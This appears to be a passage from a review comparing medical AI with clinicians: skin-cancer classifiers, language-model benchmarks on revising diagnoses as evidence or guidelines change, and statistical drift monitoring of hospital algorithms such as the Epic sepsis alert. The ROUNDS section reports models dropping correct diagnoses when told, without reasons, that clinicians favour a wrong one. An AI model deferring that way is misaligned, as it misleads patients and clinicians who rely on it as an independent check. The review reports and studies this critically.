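The reference diagnosis in this study came from a panel of other dermatologists. If the panel and the Stanford dermatologists tended to make the same mistake, that mistake would count as correct, and the algorithm might be marked wrong for disagreeing. Biopsies could reveal such mistakes in Daneshjou's study, where dermatologists missed 29% of the cancers.

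### A foundation model against 652 physicians

*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent comparison. The researchers assembled 1,117 cases with photographs and patient information, deliberately including rare and atypical tumours and keeping images of uneven quality. They tested 652 physicians on 100 cases at a time, some more than once.

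PanDerm, a foundation model, was the most accurate of the three AI systems. According to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), its developers trained it on more than 2 million skin images from 11 institutions. The table shows how often each group or model chose the correct one of nine diagnostic categories.

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
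| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient data added | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with magnified images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

Neither the clinicians nor the algorithms have a score on easier, familiar cases, so these figures show which did better on realistic cases but not whose performance fell more. The 15-point difference between the older network and PanDerm suggests that results for older algorithms, including those in the 2019 contest, may understate what current ones can do.

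PanDerm did worse when it also received ordinary photographs and patient data, although doctors usually benefit from such context. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, quotes the researchers' likely explanation, a covariate shift in the added photographs. The model had learned from close-ups, while the test photographs were taken from further away and showed more of the surroundings. A doctor can ignore an unhelpful photograph and rely on the magnified image, but a model that has learned to combine the two may make an error because of the unfamiliar photograph. Both versions of PanDerm also seemed to miss cancers on the palms and soles disproportionately often, perhaps because public training sets contain few of them.

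The ranking reversed when the question was only whether a lesion was benign or malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for the image-only model and 0.65 for the physicians. The ranking can change because some errors in naming a disease, such as calling a harmless wart-like growth a mole, don't matter when separating benign from malignant. Suppose a specialist names 74 of 100 lesions correctly and a model names 72. If 16 of the specialist's mistakes put the lesion on the wrong side of the benign-malignant line and only 8 of the model's do, the model classifies 92 lesions correctly on the simpler task and the specialist 84.

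Most of PanDerm's advantage came from recognizing benign lesions, which it did 94% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians. McNulty's article attributes the physicians' lower figure to caution, since they accepted more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, but that is only part of the explanation. For a question with two possible answers, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the published figures imply a sensitivity of about 70% for the model and 65% for the average physician. If those figures are comparable, the average physician both raised more false alarms and missed slightly more cancers. Caution produced the highest sensitivity in the study only among the most experienced physicians.

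### Which clinicians to compare with

In the two skin-lesion contests, the algorithms did worse on unfamiliar images or diagnoses but still finished ahead overall. On Stanford's biopsied lesions, they fell behind the dermatologists until the researchers fine-tuned them. The result also depends on which physicians the algorithms are compared with. In Anriot's study, the least and most experienced physicians differed by 15 points, about twice the extra loss in Chen's review. PanDerm beat the average of the 652 physicians, half of whom were 33 or younger, by six points but lost to the experts by two.

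Comparing an algorithm with family doctors sets a different standard from comparing it with dermatologists. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using magnified images detected 85.7% of melanomas, inexperienced dermatologists 78.0%, and primary care physicians 49.5%. The primary care physicians also raised the fewest false alarms, so they missed cancers partly because they called few lesions suspicious. An algorithm whose performance drops ten points in a new clinic could be a poor substitute for the specialist there and still detect more melanomas than the family doctor, whom most patients see first.

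Menzies and colleagues found such a split when they tested a phone-based algorithm on 172 suspicious lesions from 124 patients. McKnight's Senior Living reports that the algorithm's accuracy was within 1.2 percentage points of the specialists' and significantly better than the novices'. Prospective studies, which recruit patients first and then follow them, remain rare. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2024 meta-analysis that found AI comparable to expert dermatologists, but only 3 of the 53 studies in that meta-analysis were prospective.

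## Language models and physicians when evidence or guidelines change

A language model's medical knowledge dates from its training, but a user or a search tool can add newer information to the prompt. A case may depart from the usual pattern, new findings may arrive while a case is open, or medical knowledge may be revised after the model's training. If the prompt contains the new information, the model still has to change its answer by the right amount. Physicians face the same situations, but few studies have tested both physicians and models.

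### Cases that break the usual pattern

The *Einstellung effect* occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind so readily that it blocks a better one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a test built around this effect. One question offers bleeding in the brain as an answer for a patient who takes a blood thinner but has no brain. Medical texts often link blood thinners with such bleeding, but this patient cannot have it. Another question involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

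Five physicians averaged 66% on the 100 multiple-choice questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Each model took the test 15 times and often repeated the same wrong answer, a sign of overconfidence.

These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the test favoured the physicians. Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to defeat pattern matching by models and kept only those that most of a panel of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate. The physicians who took the test did not answer ordinary questions for comparison, so the odd details may have lowered their accuracy too. Most of the five physicians answered 20 of the questions incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20, about the same as on the whole test, so the questions physicians found hard were not especially hard for the model.

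*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how models respond when only the decisive details of a case change. The test has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's story but replaces the details that separate two similar diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes from one to the other. The *trap rate* is how often a model that diagnosed the first case correctly repeats that diagnosis for the second. The table shows results for five of the 17 systems tested.

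| Model | Original case correct | Both cases correct | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| Med42-8B | 6.5% | 1.2% | 44.0% |

In 100 pairs of original and altered cases, GPT-5 would diagnose about 54 of the originals correctly. On the altered versions of those 54, it would repeat the old diagnosis in 28, switch to the new correct diagnosis in 16, and switch to a third disease in 10.

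Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to the effect, but that depends on the measure. The trap rate excludes every pair whose original case the model got wrong, so Med42-8B has a lower trap rate than GPT-5 even though Med42-8B almost never solves both cases in a pair. GPT-5 solved both cases more often than any other existing system.

The low scores also reflect the choice of cases. The researchers kept only patients whose two leading diagnoses had almost equal probabilities in the source data. A doctor might keep both diagnoses open until a test distinguished between them.

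GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also helped to build the test, which included a pair only if at least two of them agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Yet when they diagnosed the cases themselves, their trap rates ranged from 46% to 61%. The models seem to be much better at confirming a proposed diagnosis than at reaching it themselves.

Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, but no physician diagnosed the cases, so there is no human trap rate to compare with.

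Chen, Zhu and colleagues also built a system around Qwen3-32B that retrieves medical literature and checks each candidate diagnosis for missing or conflicting evidence. It diagnosed 69.5% of the original cases correctly, up from 40.3%, and its trap rate fell from 43.5% to 33.8%. The system had practised on other cases from the same source, so the literature search accounts for only part of the improvement.

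### Residents and ChatGPT on the same misleading cases

*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) provides the human comparison that MedEinst lacks, though with much older models. It tested ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 on the written cases from five published experiments, in which 265 junior doctors in Dutch hospitals had diagnosed the cases with and without misleading information.

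In one experiment, the misleading information consisted of conspicuous findings that suggested the wrong disease. For example, a patient with stomach cancer smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer, all of which suggested an ulcer. In two other experiments, the patient was aggressive or otherwise difficult. In the last two, participants first read about a disease that resembled the ones they then had to diagnose.

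The table shows accuracy without and then with the misleading information, along with the model's extra loss.

| Misleading information | Residents | ChatGPT 4.0 | Model's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting findings at the start | 54% → 39% | 58% → 25% | 18 points |
| Distracting findings at the end | 54% → 44% | 58% → 34% | 14 points |
| Difficult patient, first experiment | 64% → 54% | 67% → 50% | 7 points |
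| Difficult patient, second experiment | 51% → 41% | 63% → 50% | 3 points |
| Earlier look-alike case | 55% → 39% | 75% → 75% | −16 points |
| Earlier article on a look-alike disease | 70% → 56% | 50% → 50% | −14 points |

Distracting findings reduced accuracy more at the start of a case than at the end, for both the residents and ChatGPT 4.0. One would expect this from *anchoring*, or giving too much weight to early information. ChatGPT 4.0 lost more accuracy than the residents when the misleading information was part of the case, but it lost none when the information came from an earlier case or article.

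The differences are uncertain because the experiments used only 42 cases in total. The two look-alike experiments had eight and four cases, so one case could change the model's score by 12.5 or 25 percentage points. Of the five comparisons between residents and the models, only the one with an earlier look-alike case was statistically significant. The residents were also near the start of their training, although Schmidt and colleagues cite other research in which misleading information also affected experienced physicians.

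### New findings during a case

Medical educators use the *script concordance test* to measure how well a doctor revises an opinion. The test gives a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding. The examinee rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Examiners compare the rating with those of experienced doctors because there is no single right answer.

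In 2025, McCoy and colleagues turned 750 such questions into a test for language models. According to ICT&health's *Study*, ten models did about as well as junior medical students but worse than senior residents and attending (fully trained) physicians. The models had particular trouble with irrelevant findings, which they tried to explain instead of dismissing. In an earlier version of the work, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, OpenAI's o1-preview did worse than the older GPT-4o, though it had done better on other medical tests.

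*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to sequences of findings. An emergency physician wrote each of the 194 cases from a real patient's notes and included three to five possible diagnoses. The model receives test results and examination findings one step at a time, and at each step it rates the effect of the new finding and ranks the diagnoses again. Two emergency physicians gave their own ratings, and a third settled disagreements.

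The score penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If the physicians rate a finding +2, a model's rating of +1 counts as a quarter of a full disagreement, and −2 counts as a whole one. The final figure also corrects for agreement by chance:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the eight models scored between 0.54 (Phi-4) and 0.69 (o4-mini). GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.66. Versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude that reason at length before answering did no better than the ordinary versions.

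The physicians also disagreed often, giving exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. They agreed more closely on the final ranking of diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.77. Among the models, GPT-5.2's ranking correlated best with the physicians' agreed ranking, at 0.63.

When Mehandru and colleagues added a physician's explanation of each finding, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning put the correct diagnosis first in 85.6% of cases, up from 70.1%. When they also included all the earlier explanations, it reached 88.1%. They take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but struggle to revise their beliefs step by step. However, some of the explanations came close to giving away the answer. In one, the physician wrote that a finding made a blood clot in the lung the least likely diagnosis.

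Another result from the same study fits that interpretation poorly. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning was right in 61.9% of cases when it received all the findings at once, but in 70.1% when they arrived in steps. Seven of the eight models did better with the findings in steps. If step-by-step revision were the models' main weakness, they would more likely have done worse that way.

### A model's own earlier estimate

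As a model is used for longer, its previous answers become part of the text it works from. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of this on records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a breathing tube and a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need ventilation within the next day. The researchers compared the estimates it made when the prompt included its previous estimate with those it made when the prompt did not.

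Showing the main model, Qwen3-8B, the previous estimate made its new estimate less accurate in 46% of later assessments and more accurate in 30%. Including the previous estimate reduced accuracy more often than it improved it in all eight models tested, which ranged from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

Zeng and Zhang then changed only the previous estimate, keeping the patient's current data the same. Raising the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. This increase is hard to justify because the previous estimate could add little new information. The summary of current data covered the previous 24 hours, which included nearly everything since the patient's admission.

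In another experiment, the researchers kept the previous estimate the same and made the patient's breathing data better or worse. Qwen3-8B nearly always moved its estimate in the right direction, but strong signs of worsening raised it by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. Some of this gap is inevitable, since an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. After they corrected for this, the model still reacted more to worsening when the signs were moderate or strong, but slightly more to improvement when the signs were subtle.

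Telling the model to consider the current evidence first did not significantly change its error, and warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong increased the error slightly.

Without seeing an earlier estimate, Qwen3-8B forecast only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.545), so the experiment mostly shows how a poor forecaster responds to its own poor forecasts. A stronger model might benefit from seeing its earlier estimate. No clinicians made the same forecasts, so it is unknown whether a doctor's own earlier opinion would have done more or less harm.

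### New opinions without new findings

A model should also keep its diagnosis when nothing relevant has changed. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented 1,035 cases in stages to seven small and mid-sized models and asked for a diagnosis. They then told the model that someone else favoured a particular wrong diagnosis and asked it to reconsider. The opinion came from experienced clinicians in one version and from neighbours with no medical training in the other.

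Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' wrong opinion than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. On the medical examination cases, MedGemma-27B was right 60.3% of the time after the neighbours' opinion and 25.7% after the clinicians'. To rule out other differences in wording, the researchers changed only the description of the source in a test of GPT-5-mini. The model was still less accurate when the source was clinicians (64.9%) than when it was neighbours (71.8%).

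Some deference to experienced clinicians is reasonable, since they are usually right more often than neighbours. Deference can also help: in another test, accuracy rose as more members of a five-clinician panel supported the correct diagnosis. But the clinicians in the first test gave no reasons or findings, and a model that abandons a correct diagnosis on their word alone cannot serve as an independent check on them. Physicians can be misled in the same way, including by language models.

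The tests in *ROUNDS* also show how much a model's apparent skill can depend on the form of the question. The seven models averaged 76.9% when they could choose from a list of diagnoses and 57.0% when they had to name one themselves, as a doctor usually must.

### Guidelines revised after training

A revised guideline can change the right recommendation for a patient whose condition has not changed. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,709 such revisions, found by comparing older and newer versions of clinical guidelines. They include new and withdrawn recommendations, different doses, and changes in who should receive a treatment. In the main test, 14 models received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and had to produce an up-to-date recommendation.

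The researchers checked whether each answer recognised that the guidance had changed, was clinically correct, and applied the revision in full. Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults with a disease and now limits it to those under 75 with healthy kidneys. An answer that mentions the new age limit but not the kidney requirement recognises the revision without fully applying it, and could endanger a 60-year-old with kidney failure.

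| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully applied the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 14 models, with a gap of 20 percentage points between how often it recognised a revision and how often it fully applied it. Larger models generally gave better answers than smaller ones from the same family, but did not have significantly smaller gaps.

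Full application is a stricter standard than clinical correctness. GPT-5.6 Sol did not fully apply 22% of the revisions, but only about 8% of its answers were clinically wrong, so most of its incomplete answers would still have been acceptable. Longer recommendations were also harder to apply in full, which is consistent with many of the failures being omitted details.

A less common problem was outdated guideline content, which remained in 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers. Explicitly instructing the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%, but did not significantly increase the share of revisions that the model fully applied.

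Another language model, GPT-5, did most of the grading. Two clinicians checked 300 answers and were somewhat stricter than GPT-5. They judged that 92% of these answers recognised the revision, 52% applied it in full and 79% were clinically correct. Of the 144 answers that did not fully apply the revision, they considered 61 clinically wrong.

The clinicians graded answers but did not take the test, so the study shows a weakness in the models without showing that doctors do better. Clinicians asked to restate a revised recommendation might also leave out a condition, and many are slow to adopt new practice even after reading about it.

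The models in this test did not have to find the new guideline. In a hospital, a person or system must first locate it and decide whether it applies to the patient. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, TempoMed, in which models gave inconsistent answers about guidelines from different periods, and letting them search for information corrected this only to a limited extent. Supplying the right passage removes the need to search and clearly helps. With the passage, Qwen3-4B's wording was closer to the new recommendation than the old recommendation's wording was in 90% of cases. But even with the passage, the best model gave a clinically wrong answer about once in 12 attempts.

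### Real emergency records

Most of these tests were designed to expose particular weaknesses. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reported much better results on ordinary patients. They gave o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked each for a list of possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other attending physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from a model. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

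| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at the third. Between arrival and admission, o1 gained 14.5 percentage points, while the physicians gained 23.6 and 19.7. The physicians had more room to improve, so their larger gains don't necessarily mean that they made better use of the new information. With the additional information, o1 corrected 44% of its initial misses, the first physician 53% and the second 39%. By that measure, o1 responded to new findings about as well as the physicians did.

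In the Boston study, o1's lead over physicians was largest at triage, when the least information was available. This conflicts with a common view that models need complete information to be useful. In Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, Marc Succi, who led a separate study of language models, describes their promise as supporting physicians' reasoning, provided that all the relevant data are available. But everyone in the Boston study worked from written notes, so the physicians could not see or hear the patient, which may matter most in the first few minutes. Some of what they missed would have been broken-leg cues.

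Brodeur and colleagues also compared o1-preview with 553 doctors and other practitioners on five cases that required estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The task is close to a direct test of belief updating. The practitioners' estimates varied much more than the model's. In a case of suspected heart disease, o1-preview's estimates after the test result were substantially closer to the reference values than the practitioners'. Across all five cases, o1-preview did only modestly better than GPT-4.

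On published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of those that appeared before its training data ended and 73.5% of those that appeared afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but judging from the percentages, there were only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out a drop of 20 points. The later cases also appeared less than a year after the cut-off, so little of the relevant medicine would have changed.

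The Boston study shows that a language model can diagnose real patients at least as well as two attending physicians from the same notes, which mARC-QA and MedEinst might lead a reader to doubt. But it did not test dataset shift, because the patients came from one hospital under ordinary conditions, and no new disease, test or guideline separated one group of cases from another.

Scores from emergency records also depend heavily on how answers are graded. In *ER-Reason*, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning matched the exact diagnosis code for only 39.9% of emergency visits, although it is much newer than o1. It had to give one exact code, whereas in the Boston study a list of diagnoses could count as correct if any of them was close.

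Research on changed evidence lags behind the newest models. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Boston study, gives o1's release date as December 2024, so the model was well over a year old when the final version appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most recent model scored in any of these tests of change, none of which included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Those two models were scored on a different medical test, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which requires combining information from long, fragmented patient records. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 41.7%. Such records are still difficult for the newest models, but the test does not measure whether they revise a conclusion when the evidence changes.

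## Who notices a change first

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic-records company Epic. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis within six hours. Michigan set the cut-off for an alert at 6.

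Nurses noticed the problem because the alerts added to their workload. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses had complained of too many. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, recalls that the level of alerts "felt untenable" to the nurses. Neither account mentions a drift monitor, a statistical procedure that tracks changes in an algorithm's inputs, outputs or errors.

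Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four American health systems. The table gives the hospitals' combined daily average for each week.

| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first Covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
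| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the patients least likely to trigger an alert were absent. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with an alert only from 9% to 14%. The share reached 21%, so the patients in the hospital were also triggering more alerts than before.

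The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so those additional alerts were not necessarily false. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, and an alert could have correctly warned that such a patient was in danger, even without bacterial sepsis. The nurses recognised that there were too many alerts to manage, which was a good reason to pause them, but they could not tell from the volume whether the model had become less accurate.

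A monitor might have detected the change somewhat earlier. In the third week of the pandemic (the row that starts two weeks after the first case), the 24 hospitals had an average of about 286 patients each. At the old rate, about 26 of those patients would have had an alert on a given day, but about 43 did, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand days. A monitor that tracked this share could therefore have detected the change about a week before Michigan paused the alerts. Tracking only the number of alerts would have been less useful, since that number hardly changed for the first two weeks. But Michigan's own figures may have differed from the average, and the nurses may have noticed just as early, since they probably complained some time before the hospital acted.

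The model also had a weakness that dataset shift from Covid-19 cannot explain, because it predated the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites a test at a large academic hospital, on patients from 2018 and 2019, in which the model had an AUC of 0.63. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Complaints about too many alerts would not have exposed this weakness, because a missed patient produces no alert.

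Some of the model's apparent skill came from clinicians who had already noticed the illness. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's performance dropped sharply when researchers gave it only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and dropped further when they gave it only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

### How drift monitors work

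An input monitor compares recent images, laboratory results or patient characteristics with earlier ones. An output monitor tracks the algorithm's scores or how often it raises an alert. Both can run from the first day because they don't require confirmed diagnoses. However, a change in inputs or outputs may be harmless, and a harmful concept shift may leave the inputs looking normal. An error monitor measures accuracy directly by comparing the algorithm's answers with confirmed diagnoses, but it can't do this until those diagnoses are available.

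A *two-sample test* is a common way to compare an old batch of cases with a new one. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied one to chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. A neural network first compressed each X-ray into 512 numbers. In the most sensitive version, the researchers added the 14 outputs of a diagnostic classifier, one for each abnormality it looks for. They then calculated how similar the X-rays were to one another:

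difference = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If the batches are alike, an old X-ray resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the difference is close to zero. But two random batches never match exactly, so the test also estimates how large a difference chance can produce. It pools all the X-rays, splits them at random into two batches of the original sizes, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If 3% of the random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the P value is 0.03. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the monitor reports drift.

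A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence of change one patient at a time rather than in batches. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used these charts to monitor two commercial chest X-ray products at a British hospital trust. For each finding, a simple formula used the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the product was to report it under normal conditions. The chart then compared how likely the product's actual answer was if nothing had changed with how likely it was if the odds of reporting the finding had doubled.

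Suppose the normal probability for a patient is 10%. Doubling the odds raises it to 18.2%. The chart adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two explanations:

if the product reports the finding: ln(0.182 ÷ 0.100) = +0.60
if it does not: ln(0.818 ÷ 0.900) = −0.095

In the standard version, the running total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot hide a later change. Fifty patients with five positive reports would contribute −1.3 in all, keeping the total near zero, while fifty with ten would contribute about +2.2. When the total crosses a set limit, the monitor signals a change. A lower limit catches real changes sooner but gives more false alarms. Luis and colleagues set each limit so that about 5% of 5,000 simulated periods with no change would cross it.

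### How long a change takes to show

The delay depends mostly on how many informative cases arrive each day. A standard formula gives the number needed to detect a change from a known rate p₀ to a new rate p₁:

number needed = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a test for change in one direction, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The table gives the formula's results for a doubling of the alert rate and for a fall in sensitivity, when 5% of patients have the disease.

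| Change | Cases needed | Unit seeing 50 patients a day | Doctor seeing 10 patients a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert rate rises from 10% to 20% | 69 patients | 2 days | 7 days |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% | 109 confirmed cases, or 2,180 patients | 44 days | 218 days |

The second change takes so much longer to detect because only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity. Smaller changes take longer still. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would require about 418 confirmed cases, or 167 days in the busy unit.

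These figures are optimistic for the monitor and even more so for the doctor. They assume that every diagnosis is available immediately. If confirmation takes a month, the unit's 44 days become 74. They also assume that someone finds the cases the algorithm missed, which usually requires testing patients it cleared. The table assumes the doctor keeps a perfect count of 2,180 patients over seven months. A real doctor would rely on an impression, and might also show system neglect, reacting too strongly to noisy signals and too weakly to clear ones.

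A hospital that repeats the test also accumulates false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% error rate will give two or three a year when nothing has changed. If the monitor tests 22 independent inputs at once, at least one will cross the limit by chance about two times out of three. Hospitals can set stricter limits to prevent this, but then real changes take longer to detect.

A monitor's main advantage in this calculation is that it can pool the patients of every doctor in the unit. But doctors do not always need to count cases, an advantage the calculation leaves out. If an alert recommends a drug the patient is already taking, one case is enough to show that something is wrong with the alert. Statistics are necessary when each answer looks plausible, as when an algorithm begins to miss one more cancer in ten.

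### Delays and false alarms in medical studies

Kore and colleagues tested their monitor on the arrival of Covid-19, using 239,235 X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020. The two-sample test detected the beginning and end of the first wave, but with a delay. Some delay was unavoidable because each comparison used 500 X-rays from a period of at least 30 days, which became longer when few patients came in.

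The classifier's average AUC, by contrast, barely changed, so a monitor that relied on it would have missed the pandemic. The AUC measured how well the classifier found 14 familiar abnormalities, using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The steady AUC therefore showed that the classifier still recognised those abnormalities, but not whether it would have helped anyone recognise Covid-19, which was not among them.

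Kore and colleagues also created artificial changes by adding more patients of one type to the new batch. With 4,000 X-rays in each batch, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 and over only when it reached 30%, and an increase in men only when it reached 40%. With batches of 500, the test did not detect an increase in men at any level tried. A large radiology department may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one may need months. The researchers could not explain why increases in some groups were so much easier to detect, which makes it hard for a hospital to know which changes its monitor would miss.

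*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how much late diagnoses matter. In the simulation, a classifier's positive predictive value fell from 78% to below 70%. One input monitor tested 22 features and raised scattered alarms even before the drift began, and its alarms were unrelated to the size of the drift. Another never raised an alarm. An error monitor did better when it received confirmed diagnoses promptly. When they arrived a week late, its alarms came several steps late (each step was about 1.7 days). When they arrived a month late, it raised no alarms, which was almost inevitable because the simulation covered only about 33 days. But many real diagnoses take a month or more to confirm, and the paper treats a year as the most realistic delay for mental illness.

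Slow changes are also easy to miss if the monitor tracks the wrong measure. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed algorithms for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one hospital, all three algorithms raised slightly more alerts over the years and wrongly flagged more patients, while the AUC and the frequency of the diseases stayed similar. Staff there had probably begun recording more observations per patient, which gave the algorithms more occasions to raise an alert. Alerts did not increase at the other hospital. Tracking only the AUC would not have revealed the increase in false alarms, much as it would not reveal the calibration drift in the older kidney-injury models.

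A real shift may turn out to be harmless. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, used an algorithm to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how the algorithm's input monitor detected a shift in mid-2023 in lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. Researchers then ran the algorithm on the following 15 months of data, with and without a correction for the shift. They concluded that a similar shift in a more important input could have affected the risk scores, which suggests that this one had little effect. The monitor worked as intended because it prompted a check, but the case is weak evidence that monitoring prevented harm.

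At the British trust, the cumulative-sum charts of Luis and colleagues signalled a change in four findings. One product began to report one finding more often than expected and two findings less often. The other product reported a mass in the middle of the chest more often than expected. Some or all of these signals may be false, because each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the researchers did not adjust for the number of charts. If each product had 20 findings, and each finding had one chart for increases and one for decreases, the 80 charts would give about four false signals even if nothing had changed. The study had no confirmed diagnoses that could show whether the signals were false.

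The researchers had planned the same analysis at a second trust, but the monitoring platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before they had extracted it. A hospital investigating a slow change would have faced the same problem.

Many hospitals have much weaker monitoring than this. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, sets a minimum of one re-evaluation a year, and Abdelqader and colleagues write that most AI tools in clinical use never receive a systematic one. The nurses at Michigan got their alert switched off within a month of the first Covid-19 patient, which is very fast compared with an annual review.

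### What clinicians report, and what they miss

The best evidence on clinicians' reports comes from simpler software. Many hospitals use alerts based on hand-written rules, such as a reminder to test thyroid function in patients who take a certain heart drug. These rules do not learn from data, but like a frozen algorithm, they can fail because they stay the same when the hospital changes its data or software.

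In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used the pattern of alerts before and after each failure to estimate how many alerts the rules should have produced during it.

| Cause | Effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| New internal code for a heart drug | About 9,800 missing reminders | By chance, more than three years later |
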